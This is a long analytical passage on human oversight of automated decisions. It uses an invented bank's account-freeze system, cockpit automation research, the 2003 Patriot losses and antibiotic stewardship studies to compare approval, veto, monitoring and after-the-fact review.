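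Now suppose that the reviewer must approve every freeze, but one click approves 500. Each freeze depends on her click, so she is in the loop under Baum and Laux's definition. Examining the 500 cases properly would take her 50 hours, and about 25 of them will be mistaken. If she can remove individual cases from the batch, she has some power over each one, though she may not have time to use it. If she can only accept or reject the whole batch, she can't spare one innocent customer without also leaving about 475 rightly suspected accounts open. A description of such a system should state how many decisions depend on a single act and whether the reviewer can separate them.

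A different problem arises when two reviewers share a queue and either one can approve a freeze. Neither reviewer is necessary, because the other could approve it, so a strict reading of the definition puts neither of them in the loop. They are not on the loop either, since the account stays open if both do nothing. Yet no account can be frozen unless a human approves it. The ten reviewers who share the bank's 1,000 daily proposals are in the same position, and this is normal wherever several people share the reviewing.

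At the bank, some reviewer acts in every freeze, but no single reviewer acts in all of them. Baum and Laux define the role for a particular person, so their definition depends on whether the same reviewer acts every time, while a customer who wants to know whether a human was involved cares only that some reviewer acted. It is therefore better to define "in the loop" by whether a human must act, no matter which human it is. If the bank required both signatures, each reviewer would be in the loop under either definition.

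### Where the process begins and ends

*What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and works out how to intercept it.

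If the process begins when the pilot looks at the radar, the human is in the loop, because no attack happens unless she launches the missile. If it begins when the missile switches on its own radar, the human is out of the loop, because the card describes no way for the pilot to affect what follows. Both descriptions are accurate, but the wider one can obscure the fact that the launch, though necessary for the missile to hit anything, may not determine what it hits. If a different aircraft entered that volume of space and the missile locked on to it, the attack would have required the pilot's decision, but she would not have chosen the target.

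Crootof and colleagues make the same point with a lift. No human has been in the loop for moving a lift to a requested floor since the attendants left, but every passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. They also criticise the International Committee of the Red Cross for concentrating on autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. This focus leaves people who build or operate systems that only recommend targets out of the discussion, although their work can also lead to deaths.

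At the bank, the managers' position depends on where the process starts. If it starts when a case arrives, the managers who set the threshold have anticipatory control. If it starts when they set the threshold, they are in the loop, because no account can freeze without their contribution. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) widens the process further to include design, development and governance. This shows how many people shape a system, but it also means that every system has a human in the loop, so the phrase no longer distinguishes one system from another.

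The end point matters as much. Suppose a bank's system immediately puts a hold on a suspicious account, and a reviewer must approve the hold before it becomes a formal freeze. The bank can truthfully say that no freeze occurs without human approval, but the customer's card stops working as soon as the hold begins, before any human is involved.

For a claim about an individual case, a sensible convention is to treat the process as starting when the case arrives and ending when the affected person first feels the effect. Between those points, a human can still prevent the harm to that person. The convention leaves out decisions by managers and engineers, so a full description has to cover those separately. Official texts set these boundaries differently, so a system may count as having a human in the loop under one rule but not another.

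### Whether a mandatory sign-off is oversight

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor operations and intervene when necessary, to substantially reduce the risks from an AI system. They conclude that oversight is by nature an on-the-loop role. An overseer watches from outside and can step in without taking part in every decision. An approver is part of the process, and one who clicks "approve" every time is in the loop without overseeing anything. If the bank's reviewer has a queue to clear, her job is to process freezes as well as question them. Baum and Laux warn that people who oversee a process they also run face conflicts of interest and may trust the machine too readily.

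On the other side, a careful approver seems to meet every condition in the definition. She can be trained, examine each proposal and refuse the bad ones before they do harm. The definition doesn't require the process to be able to run without her. Chiodo and colleagues take another list of conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and others: understanding the system, having the self-control to act on one's judgement, having the power to intervene and having the right intentions. An approver can meet all of these too.

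In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify these arrangements differently, using ideas from the theory of computation. They treat the human as an oracle, a source of answers that a program can consult, and ask whether the human's answer can change what the program produces. If the human can only let the program proceed or halt it, they call the arrangement trivial monitoring and match it to the on-the-loop category. If the human's single answer becomes the output, they call it endpoint action. If the program consults the human repeatedly and the answers shape what it does next, they call it involved interaction. Their example is a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject, several routes to choose from, or a series of choices throughout the planning.

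The competing definitions therefore classify the bank's possible arrangements differently:

| Arrangement | Crootof and colleagues | Baum and Laux | Chiodo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freeze needs the reviewer's yes | In | In | On (trivial monitoring) |
| A freeze goes ahead unless the reviewer stops it | In | On (synchronous) | On (trivial monitoring) |
| The reviewer chooses among five responses | In | In | In (endpoint action) |

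Chiodo and colleagues distinguish the approver, who contributes nothing to the content of the decision, from the reviewer with five options, who can replace a freeze with a telephone call. The causal test misses this difference. But their model assumes that the oracle answers at once, so it cannot represent a human who fails to answer. It also puts approval and veto in the same category, although their default outcomes are opposite. Chiodo and colleagues label the proceed-or-halt role "trivial", but add that it can still be crucial for safety.

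Much of the dispute about sign-offs is about wording, because Baum and Laux accept that one person can be both approver and overseer. They would say that a careful approver also has a supervisory role. Refusing a freeze belongs to both roles, so the difference between them is clearer when the system as a whole goes wrong. Suppose a faulty update makes it propose a freeze for every customer who has just moved house. Ten approvers with six minutes for each case could protect every customer by refusing each proposal. But each approver would see only some of the proposals, so perhaps nobody would notice the pattern, and none of the ten might have the authority to stop the system.

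A sign-off can therefore count as oversight of individual cases if the approver has the time, information and authority to refuse. It counts as oversight of the system only if she can also see patterns and act on them. Baum and Laux propose adding layers of oversight, with somebody outside the queue reviewing results in aggregate. They also suggest showing the approver where her judgements differ from an independent benchmark.

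The approver's view of a case may also depend on the machine. Baum and Laux contrast a judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of the case with a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through a computer-generated overlay and could not identify them without it. Both are in the loop, but only the judge could have reached her view without the machine. At the bank, a reviewer who reads the transactions is closer to the judge. If she sees only the fraud score, the account still cannot be frozen without her approval, but she has no independent grounds for refusing it.

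## Approval, veto and monitoring

A person can affect a decision before or while it takes effect by approving it, vetoing it or monitoring the system that makes it. At the invented bank, the three arrangements differ in how a case reaches the reviewer, what her silence means, what happens when she has too much to do and what record remains.

| | Approval | Veto | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What draws her attention | A request that waits for her answer | A notice with a deadline | An alarm, or something she happens to notice |
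| What her silence means | No | Yes | Nothing, because nobody asked her |
| What happens if she is overloaded | Cases pile up | Cases take effect unseen | The system keeps running, and she sees a smaller share of its work |
| What record remains | An answer for every case | Her vetoes | The system's actions and her interventions |

None of these records proves that the reviewer examined a case. An approval shows that somebody said yes, but that person may not have read the file. Under veto, a freeze that nobody stopped looks the same whether the reviewer studied it and agreed or was away from her desk. The bank could tell the two apart only if it also recorded which cases she opened and how long she kept them open.

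### Management by consent and management by exception

In aviation, approval is called management by consent. Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation for NASA, used the term for automation that works toward the pilots' goals by itself but needs their agreement before it starts a new phase of flight or a critical procedure. For example, an Airbus A320 does not begin a programmed descent from cruise until a pilot enables it. If both pilots are distracted, the aircraft stays at its cruising altitude.

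Under management by exception, the automation does everything the flight requires unless the pilot objects. The term covers both veto and monitoring, because the automation need not announce each action or wait before taking it. A bank reviewer who has 15 minutes to stop each freeze manages by exception, and so does one who only watches the day's total on a screen.

Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace the idea to early writers on factory management such as Frederick Taylor. In 1911 Taylor recommended that managers receive only short summaries, in which an assistant had already marked the especially good and bad departures from the average. Computers later took over the assistant's job.

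*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred management by consent, in which the automation needs their approval to act. The reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when they had little time or a heavy workload, or when the task was less critical. This makes sense because each request for consent takes attention, but pilots who are short of time are also less likely to notice an action they should stop.

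### Three reviewers and a hundred freezes an hour

The bank's 1,000 proposed freezes a day come to 100 an hour. Three reviewers, each taking six minutes a case, would together clear 30 an hour.

Under approval, the queue grows by 70 cases an hour and reaches 700 by the end of the day. If the reviewers take the oldest case first, a case that arrives an hour after opening waits about two hours and twenty minutes, and later cases wait longer. At the system's usual error rate, about 665 of the 700 waiting accounts are rightly suspected but still open. The team cannot catch up the next day, because another 1,000 proposals arrive.

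A growing queue at least makes the shortage of staff obvious. The bank might hire seven more reviewers, or it might tell its current three to keep up, which would give them 1 minute and 48 seconds for each case. The queue would disappear and the records would show a human approval for every freeze, but the reviewers would not have had enough time to examine any of them properly.

Now suppose the bank uses a veto with a 15-minute window. The reviewers can still examine at most 30 of the 100 cases that arrive each hour, so at least 70 per cent of the freezes take effect without review. Over a day, that is 700 accounts, including about 35 whose owners have done nothing wrong. Every case leaves the list within 15 minutes, so the managers don't see a growing queue that would alert them to the problem.

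Suppose that *a* cases arrive each hour and the team can examine *c* of them, where *c* is smaller than *a*. If each case needs approval, the queue grows by *a* − *c* cases an hour, whereas if cases go ahead unless vetoed, at least a share of 1 − *c*/*a* take effect without being examined.

The unseen share can be much larger if the reviewers work in the wrong order. Suppose they always open the pending case closest to its deadline. Within about twenty minutes, the case at the top of the list has less than a minute left. The reviewer needs six minutes to examine it, so the account freezes before she reaches a view, and by then the next case is about to expire too. The team works without a break but doesn't stop any of the freezes. To use the veto at all, the reviewers have to skip cases with less than six minutes left. A longer window would not remove the problem, because the team would still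 clear only 30 cases an hour.

Under monitoring, the system freezes all 100 accounts each hour without sending any to an employee for review. The three employees might watch the number of freezes, the kinds of customers affected and the complaints. They would probably notice if a faulty update doubled the freezes to 200 an hour, but they would have no reason to notice the usual five wrongful freezes, because those are part of a normal hour. They could check individual files for mistakes, but each would still take six minutes, and they would not know which to open first.

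### What pilots agree to

The arithmetic assumes that a reviewer who examines a case properly will spot a mistake. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested a similar assumption with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions (clearances). The automation proposed goals and actions, which the pilot could refuse. Every descent contained a conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse or intervene.

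*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, something is wrong with the clearance itself. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, like an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries it out in an undesirable way.

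The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how automation can take an extra action that the pilot didn't request. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions for the approach, because the old ones may no longer apply. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet those restrictions. Pilots tend to check that the automation has done what they asked, so they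 look for the new runway and often miss the deletion.

The same thing could happen at the bank. A reviewer approves a freeze, expecting it only to block the customer's card, but the system also cancels the standing order that pays the customer's rent. The reviewer has consented to an action while understanding only part of it. If the bank wants informed consent, the screen has to list everything the freeze will do.

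Convenience can also weaken the check. Olson reports a 1999 simulator study in which one version of the equipment loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to descend to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some of them looked for a fault in the autopilot, which was following the clearance correctly.

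Distrusting the automation does not seem to solve the problem. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, as one might expect, but so did pilots with low trust in the automation. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation had also learnt less about how it behaved, and so didn't know what to look for.

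These results show that consent can fail among professionals doing familiar work, but not that management by exception would have done better, because a pilot who misses a conflict under that arrangement also lets the action through. The pilots also met a conflict in every descent, far more often than in normal flying, and people usually find rare problems harder to catch.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two strategies in a 2002 experiment with simulated drones. Twelve people each supervised one, two or four aircraft under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. The computer's advice was always correct for half of the participants and correct 95 per cent of the time for the others. Performance was clearly better under management by consent than under either alternative. The effects on workload, awareness and trust were less clear, because they also depended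 on the number of aircraft and the quality of the advice.

This is direct but limited evidence for consent. Twelve people are a small sample, and four aircraft produce far fewer than a hundred requests an hour. If the participants had time to answer every request, the experiment supports approval more strongly at a bank with ten reviewers than at a bank with three.

### Recognising an exception

Management by exception lets people save their attention for the few cases that need it, provided something tells them which cases those are. Dekker and Woods distinguish anomalies from exceptions. An anomaly is unusual behaviour in the process itself, while an exception is a situation that whoever is in charge is handling badly or may soon be unable to handle. A thunderstorm in the path of an airliner is an anomaly, but it is not an exception if the crew are already flying around it.

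All 1,000 suspicious accounts at the bank are anomalies, but only the 50 that the system is about to freeze by mistake are exceptions. The system cannot mark these as mistakes, because if it could, it would not propose freezing them. It might be able to mark the cases in which it has least confidence. Under a veto, the reviewers would do better to start with those cases, provided that mistakes are more common among them.

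Dekker and Woods also studied how hard it is to decide when to intervene. They gathered four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a map of a future airspace in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. The group had to deal with an aircraft that had lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude just after starting to climb, while a wave of traffic approached.

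One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft at once. The others objected that this would be a scramble and would space the aircraft more widely than necessary. They considered asking every crew to announce its manoeuvres, but the controller would then get too many messages. Taking charge of only the nearest aircraft seemed risky, because nobody could know what the aircraft behind them would do. After the group had rejected each plan, one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all.

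Dekker and Woods describe a double bind for controllers deciding when to intervene. If they intervene early, they have to take on many aircraft with little evidence to justify the disruption. If they wait for better evidence, they may have too little time left to help. They can't easily learn the right moment from experience, because an early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was needed.

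An alarm that sounds when a measurement passes a set value doesn't settle when the supervisor should take over, because that value may be too low or too high. Dekker and Woods preferred a machine that continuously shows how hard it is working to stay on target, so that the supervisor can look into a problem before she has to take over.

The account comes from one group's untimed discussion of a future system, so it describes the dilemma better than it shows how people cope with it. A bank employee who monitors the system could face the same dilemma when the number of account freezes suddenly doubles. The cause may be a faulty update or a real wave of fraud. Halting the system at once may leave thousands of pounds unprotected, but if she investigates for an hour, another 200 accounts will freeze.

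### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot missile-defence system, which Schmitt and Thurnher used as their example of a weapon with a human on the loop, gave its crews much less time. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, according to SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work*, another battery locked on to an American F-16 but did not fire. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot.

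A Defense Science Board (2005) task force investigated the loss of the two aircraft. The system had classified one as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries also received little information from other radars and could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

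The task force thought this protocol was needed for a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to the conditions of 2003. In 30 days, the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile (a hypothetical rate, not one from the investigation), it would have raised about ten false alarms, slightly more than the number of real missiles. A crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong about half the time, even though the system would have classified almost every aircraft correctly.

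The Patriot case is often cited as a warning about vetoes under time pressure, but the crews may not have had a pure veto. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that the battery had 60 seconds to decide whether the approaching dot was a friendly aircraft or a missile, and then opened fire. US Central Command said, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense" and followed the existing procedures. The AI Incident Database, which reprints The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the Hornet as lost after an approval to fire. In both cases, people may have approved a wrong classification rather than failed to veto it.

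When a crew has only a minute to act, approval and veto differ little, because in both cases the crew must find a reason to prevent the launch. In 2003 the crew would have had to look for that reason on the same displays, with the same faulty identification equipment, under either arrangement. The choice would still matter if the crew could not decide in time, because the system would launch by default under a veto but not under a requirement for approval.

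An army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended running the systems manually instead of automatically and marking out safe areas for friendly aircraft in advance. The task force also wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training, and called for repairs to the identification equipment and better links with other air-defence systems. Those repairs may matter more than the extra control, since an operator who has to approve each launch still needs a way to tell whether the target is friendly.

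### When doing nothing is dangerous

The main argument for requiring approval is that most lapses in a reviewer's attention result in no action. For example, a system that needs approval to freeze an account will not freeze it if the reviewer is ill, her screen crashes or the message never arrives. This protection fails when a reviewer clicks "yes" out of habit, because the system then acts on a request she has not properly considered. A manager who insists on an empty queue encourages that habit.

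The argument also assumes that inaction does less harm than a wrong action. The Patriots' nine engagements show why that assumption can be wrong. The task force judged eight of them successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the incoming missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. If the crews had needed more time to approve a launch than a missile took to arrive, waiting for their approval would have left people undefended.

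When an engine fails just after take-off, the idle propeller drags the aircraft to one side. Some aircraft therefore have a device that turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind without the pilot's approval. Such devices have caused several accidents by shutting down working engines. The need to act quickly can justify acting without consent, but it also leaves the pilot no time to catch the device's mistake.

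The bank's choice between approval and veto depends on the 700 cases a day that its three reviewers cannot reach. Let *L* again be the loss from leaving a fraudulent account open and *H* the harm from freezing an innocent one. Under approval, the unreviewed accounts stay open, for a total loss of 665*L*, while under veto they are frozen, for a total harm of 35*H*. Approval is therefore the better default only if a wrongful freeze is more than 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudulent account open. With ten reviewers, the bank could review every case and require approval without this loss.

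A fixed default may also become wrong when conditions change. In a heavy missile attack, most of the objects a Patriot classifies as missiles may be missiles, and waiting for approval could lead to many deaths. When the sky is full of friendly aircraft, firing without waiting for approval puts their pilots at risk. If the error rate of the bank's system rose from 5 to 50 per cent, half of the 700 unreviewed freezes would be wrongful, and approval would be the better default whenever *H* was larger than *L*.

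## Review after the fact compared with prior approval

Under approval or veto, the invented bank's reviewer can stop a wrongful freeze before it affects the customer, but in after-the-fact review the account is already frozen when she opens the file. The difference is whether she can act before the decision takes effect, however much time has passed. She is giving prior approval even if a proposed freeze waits three days for her answer, and she is reviewing after the fact even if she opens the file ten seconds after the account has frozen.

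Many decisions keep having effects after they are made. Suppose a bank wrongly freezes a customer's account on Monday, and the customer's rent is due on Wednesday. A reviewer who lifts the freeze on Tuesday is too late to help with the shopping the customer couldn't pay for on Monday, but the rent will go through. Later review can thus prevent harm that hasn't happened yet, much as prior approval does. It can't do this when the whole effect arrives at once, as when a bank releases a payment to a thief who withdraws the money within minutes.

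### Appeals, audits and patterns

Later review takes three main forms. In an appeal, an affected person asks the bank to look again at her case. In a random audit, staff thoroughly examine cases chosen by lot. In a pattern review, analysts compare the records of many cases without opening the individual files.

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes a similar choice in how the American Congress supervises government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups challenge the agency, and responds when they complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer fire alarms, because patrols take up time on decisions nobody objects to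 and still cover only a small sample. At the bank, appeals work like fire alarms, and audits and pattern reviews work like patrols.

Review that relies on appeals finds an error only if somebody has a reason to appeal. A customer whose account was frozen by mistake has a reason, and she may also know something the bank doesn't, such as that she was on holiday. But a thief whose account stays open will not report the bank's error, and in general people don't appeal against errors in their favour. The thief's victim may complain, but she may not know where her money went. If the bank judged its system by appeals alone, it could keep raising the threshold for a freeze until the appeals stopped, without noticing that it was missing more fraud.

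Appeals are also a poor measure of how many freezes are wrongful. Some innocent customers don't know how to appeal, others give up halfway, and some thieves appeal in the hope of getting the account back.

A pattern review can cover every case with little work. Suppose two of the day's 1,000 freezes normally involve customers who have just moved house, and after a software update the number rises to 12. The total barely changes, but a count by type of customer shows a sixfold increase. The analysts can't tell from the count whether the extra freezes are wrong, so somebody still has to open the files. They can find patterns only in details the bank records, and an error present since the system's first day will not show up as a change.

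### What a daily sample of 100 finds

Suppose the bank's system now freezes accounts by itself, and one auditor spends each day examining a random 100 of the 1,000 freezes. Suppose also that ten of the day's 50 mistaken freezes come from a single software fault, which therefore affects 1 per cent of all freezes.

Each of those ten freezes has a 90 per cent chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that all ten stay out is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, so the auditor has about a 65 per cent chance of drawing at least one. If she examines a share *s* of all cases, and *k* of them come from the fault, then approximately

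chance of drawing at least one = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

Over five days the fault causes 50 wrongful freezes, and the chance of drawing at least one rises above 99 per cent.

The audit does much less for individual customers. Nobody sees 90 per cent of the cases, so the auditor sees only about five of the 50 freezes that the fault causes in five days. The other customers remain locked out unless they appeal or the bank identifies the fault and searches for everyone affected.

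These are the chances of drawing a faulty case, but the auditor also has to recognise it. If she recognises only half of the ones she examines, her chance of catching at least one falls to about 40 per cent in a day and 92 per cent in five days. She then has to notice that the mistakes have a common cause. Her daily sample contains about five mistaken freezes, and on average the fault causes only one of them. If she records the cause of every mistake, a repeated cause will probably stand out within the week, since she has nearly a 90 per cent chance of drawing at least three cases caused by the fault in five days.

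Rare faults take much longer to find. A fault that affects one freeze in 10,000 occurs at the bank about once every ten days. The sample includes only one freeze in ten, so the auditor would wait 100 days, on average, to see a case. An appeal might reveal the fault much sooner.

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Institutions can use it to assess themselves, but it is not a formal test of compliance. One item is to sample decision logs at a defined rate, such as 10 per cent, the rate used by the invented bank. The chance of finding a fault also depends on the number of decisions. An office that makes 50 decisions a day and samples 10 per cent examines five files. If a fault affects 1 per cent of its decisions, the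 office needs 20 days to have a 65 per cent chance of sampling at least one faulty decision, which the bank has in one day.

Another item on the checklist is that samples should include both positive and negative outcomes. For the bank, this would mean auditing accounts that the system left open, which can reveal errors that appeals never do. But fraud is rare among those accounts. If one in 1,000 is fraudulent, a daily sample of 100 will include a fraudulent one about once every ten days. The bank could find more by sampling extra accounts from just below the threshold, but it would have to correct for this when estimating how much fraud it misses overall.

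The EDPS list also includes accessible appeals, regular audits of decision logs, analysis of every case in which a person overrode the system, and root-cause investigations after failures. An institution that did all of this would check decisions routinely and also review them in response to complaints and failures.

### Antibiotics approved beforehand or reviewed later

Hospitals trying to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics have directly compared prior approval with later review. Doctors make the original decisions, so the comparisons provide evidence about the timing of review but not about people's trust in machines. Under prior authorisation, a doctor needs permission from a pharmacist or specialist before giving a patient certain drugs. Under audit with feedback, the patient starts the drug, and a reviewer later recommends that the doctor continue, change or stop it.

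In June 2009 the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania stopped requiring prior approval for three common antibiotics and began to review the patients who were taking them. In *Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship*, Mehta, Haynes and colleagues (2014) compared the 24 months on either side of the change, with 55,336 patients in total. They measured days of therapy per 1,000 days that patients spent in hospital. A patient who takes two antibiotics for three days adds six days of therapy.

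Under prior approval, the use of broad-spectrum drugs against gram-negative bacteria, a large group that includes *E. coli*, had been falling by 4.00 of these units a month. After the switch, it rose by 0.80 a month. Hospital stays had been getting shorter but became longer after the switch.

The results for all antimicrobial drugs are less clear. Total use had been falling by 9.75 units a month, and the study's abstract reports an increase of 9.65 a month after the switch. But the abstract also reports an increase of 4.80 for broad-spectrum drugs, and that figure is the difference between the old and new trends, according to Jenkins (2015), in *Prior Authorization versus Prospective Audit with Provider Feedback*. If the 9.65 is also a difference between trends, total use levelled off after the switch.

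Jenkins also considered the drugs that needed approval throughout. Among these, use of other broad-spectrum antibiotics did not change significantly, which suggests that the switch caused the rise in use of the drugs that no longer needed approval. But use of antifungal drugs, which had been declining, also rose, even though doctors still needed approval to prescribe them, so something else in the hospital may have changed at about the same time.

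Tamma, Avdic and colleagues (2016), in *What Is the More Effective Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention*, found the opposite with a different design. Two medical teams worked under prior approval for four months while two others worked under later review, then the teams swapped. Among the 1,508 patients who received antibiotics, the median was eight days of therapy under prior approval and six under later review. In both halves of the trial, antibiotic use fell in the teams under later review and stayed about level in the teams under prior approval.

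The researchers also checked how much of the treatment broke the hospital's guidelines:

| | Day 1 of treatment | Day 3 of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | 34% | 41% |
| Later review | 57% | 36% |

Prior approval led to better choices at the start, when the approver could refuse a drug. By the third day, treatment was somewhat better under later review, because reviewers had been able to correct it. This helps to explain why the two studies disagree. A count of days of therapy includes both unnecessary courses and necessary ones that doctors continue for too long. Prior approval mainly prevents unnecessary courses, while later review mainly prevents overlong ones, so the better method depends on which problem is more common in a particular hospital.

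The reviews also differed in strength. At Pennsylvania they covered only three drugs, while Tamma's trial included patients on any antibiotic. According to slides from SHEA, an American society for hospital epidemiology, two specialists in that trial met each team in person at the same time every weekday. A hospital with weaker reviews might not get the same results.

Tamma's trial is better evidence about cause and effect because it compared both methods in the same months, so a hospital-wide change would have affected both groups. But it involved only four teams for eight months. All four had previously worked under prior approval, so review after the fact was new to them, and its effect might have faded. Mehta's study was much larger and longer but had no comparable group that kept the old method.

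Neither study isolates the effect of timing, because the two kinds of reviewer usually have different powers. Guideline Central lists direct control over antibiotic use as an advantage of prior approval. A reviewer who comes in after the patient has started a drug normally only gives advice, which the doctor can ignore.

A third comparison shows why some hospitals choose later review anyway. Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, planned to test both methods in four hospitals in North Carolina. The hospitals rejected strict prior approval, largely because their leaders believed doctors did not want their prescriptions restricted. The researchers substituted "modified preauthorization", in which patients could have the first dose before a pharmacist approved the drug. Despite its name, this was after-the-fact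 review of the first dose and prior approval of the rest.

Under later review, about three days into treatment, antibiotic use was about 4 per cent lower than in the same months of the previous year. Under the modified approval, it did not clearly change. The trial therefore supports later review over a weakened form of approval, but it can't show how strict approval would have performed. Pharmacists reached only 31 per cent of the eligible patients. Of the 80 doctors who answered a survey question about it, 25 admitted prescribing a different antibiotic at least once to avoid the pharmacist. Bank staff might avoid a review in the same way, for example by blocking payments on an account if only freezes need checking.

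Jenkins suggested combining the methods, with approval at the start and a review 48 to 72 hours later. The bank could do something similar. A reviewer who approves a freeze has to decide before the customer can explain, but two days later a colleague may have heard the customer explain about a hotel booking and a lost phone.

### Judging with hindsight

Later information can also distort a review. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave participants a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those participants rated that ending as more likely than the other participants did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

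Hindsight may have influenced the reviewers in North Carolina. Anderson and colleagues report that pharmacists judged 41.0 per cent of the antibiotics inappropriate in later review, compared with 20.4 per cent under the modified approval. They had culture results for 53 per cent of later reviews and 28 per cent of earlier ones. Much of the difference in judgements may be legitimate, because a drug that was sensible when prescribed can become unnecessary once the laboratory identifies the infection. Some of it may be due to hindsight, but the study can't separate the two, and nobody checked the pharmacists' judgements.

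A reviewer at the bank should use everything the bank now knows to decide whether a freeze should continue, but only what was on file at the time to judge whether the system had good grounds for it. If she judges the system using later information, she may blame it for a freeze that looked reasonable until the customer explained, or excuse one with poor grounds because the customer turned out to be a thief. The bank can reduce this risk by storing each file as it stood when the system froze the account, and by withholding the outcome until the reviewer has recorded her view of the system's grounds.

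### Harm before the correction

Even when an appeal succeeds, the wrong decision stays in force until the appeal is decided. Suppose a bank mistakenly freezes 50 customers' accounts each day, and every one of those customers appeals immediately and wins. If the bank takes three days to decide each appeal, about 150 innocent customers will be locked out of their accounts at any time, compared with about 50 if it takes one day. An appeal's value to these customers also depends on whether the harm can be reversed, since the bank can restore access to the money but may be unable to undo a missed rent payment.

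Prior approval can also cause harm while people wait. *Guidelines for Antibiotic Prescription in Intensive Care Unit* warns that it may delay the start of treatment. Later review avoids this delay.

The European Union's rules for online platforms provide for human review after the fact. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to complain about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. The platform may automate the original decision, but it must decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and may not rely on automated means alone. This wording leaves some doubt about how closely staff must look at each complaint.

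Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) points out that a human has to be involved only in the review after the fact, and questions whether such a review can correct errors or prevent harm once an automated removal has taken effect. If a platform removes a campaigner's post the day before a vote and restores it a week later when it upholds her complaint, the post is back too late to influence the vote.

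Article 20 partly deals with the one-sidedness of appeals. Someone who reports a post as illegal can also complain if the platform decides to leave it up, so people on both sides of a decision can challenge it. The bank has no equivalent process, because nobody outside it knows which suspicious accounts it has decided to leave open. Even on a platform, a harmful post that nobody reports will not lead to a complaint.

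### The work of checking samples

Staff who review decisions after the fact are under less time pressure than staff with a veto, but the job can still be hard to do well. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. As part of their normal job, the tutors checked an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. The students had 2,493 interactions with it, too many for anyone to review as they happened. Each week, tutors read at least five anonymised conversations and wrote feedback on what the assistant should have done differently.

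The tutors had enough freedom and found the workload manageable, but they described the reading as repetitive and could not see whether their feedback made any difference. It made none for most of the course, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before students encountered any changes based on it. The researchers used the feedback only once, in the ninth week, when they revised the assistant's instructions to require shorter explanations and hints that gave less away. The tutors still doubted that their feedback had an effect after this change.

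The tutors also had no agreed standard for what counted as an error. One tutor realised they had objected to something in one chat and to its opposite in another. The researchers concluded that a better interface could display a standard and show where tutors disagreed, but that someone in charge had to set the standard.

Some changes to the interface did help. The tutors valued a page for sharing conversations with one another and a filter that let them choose which ones to review, for example by length. The filter made the work less monotonous, but if reviewers choose the cases that interest them, their sample is no longer random, and nobody can use it to estimate how often the system makes mistakes. The bank could avoid this by giving its auditor a random sample for part of the day and letting her follow up her own suspicions for the rest.

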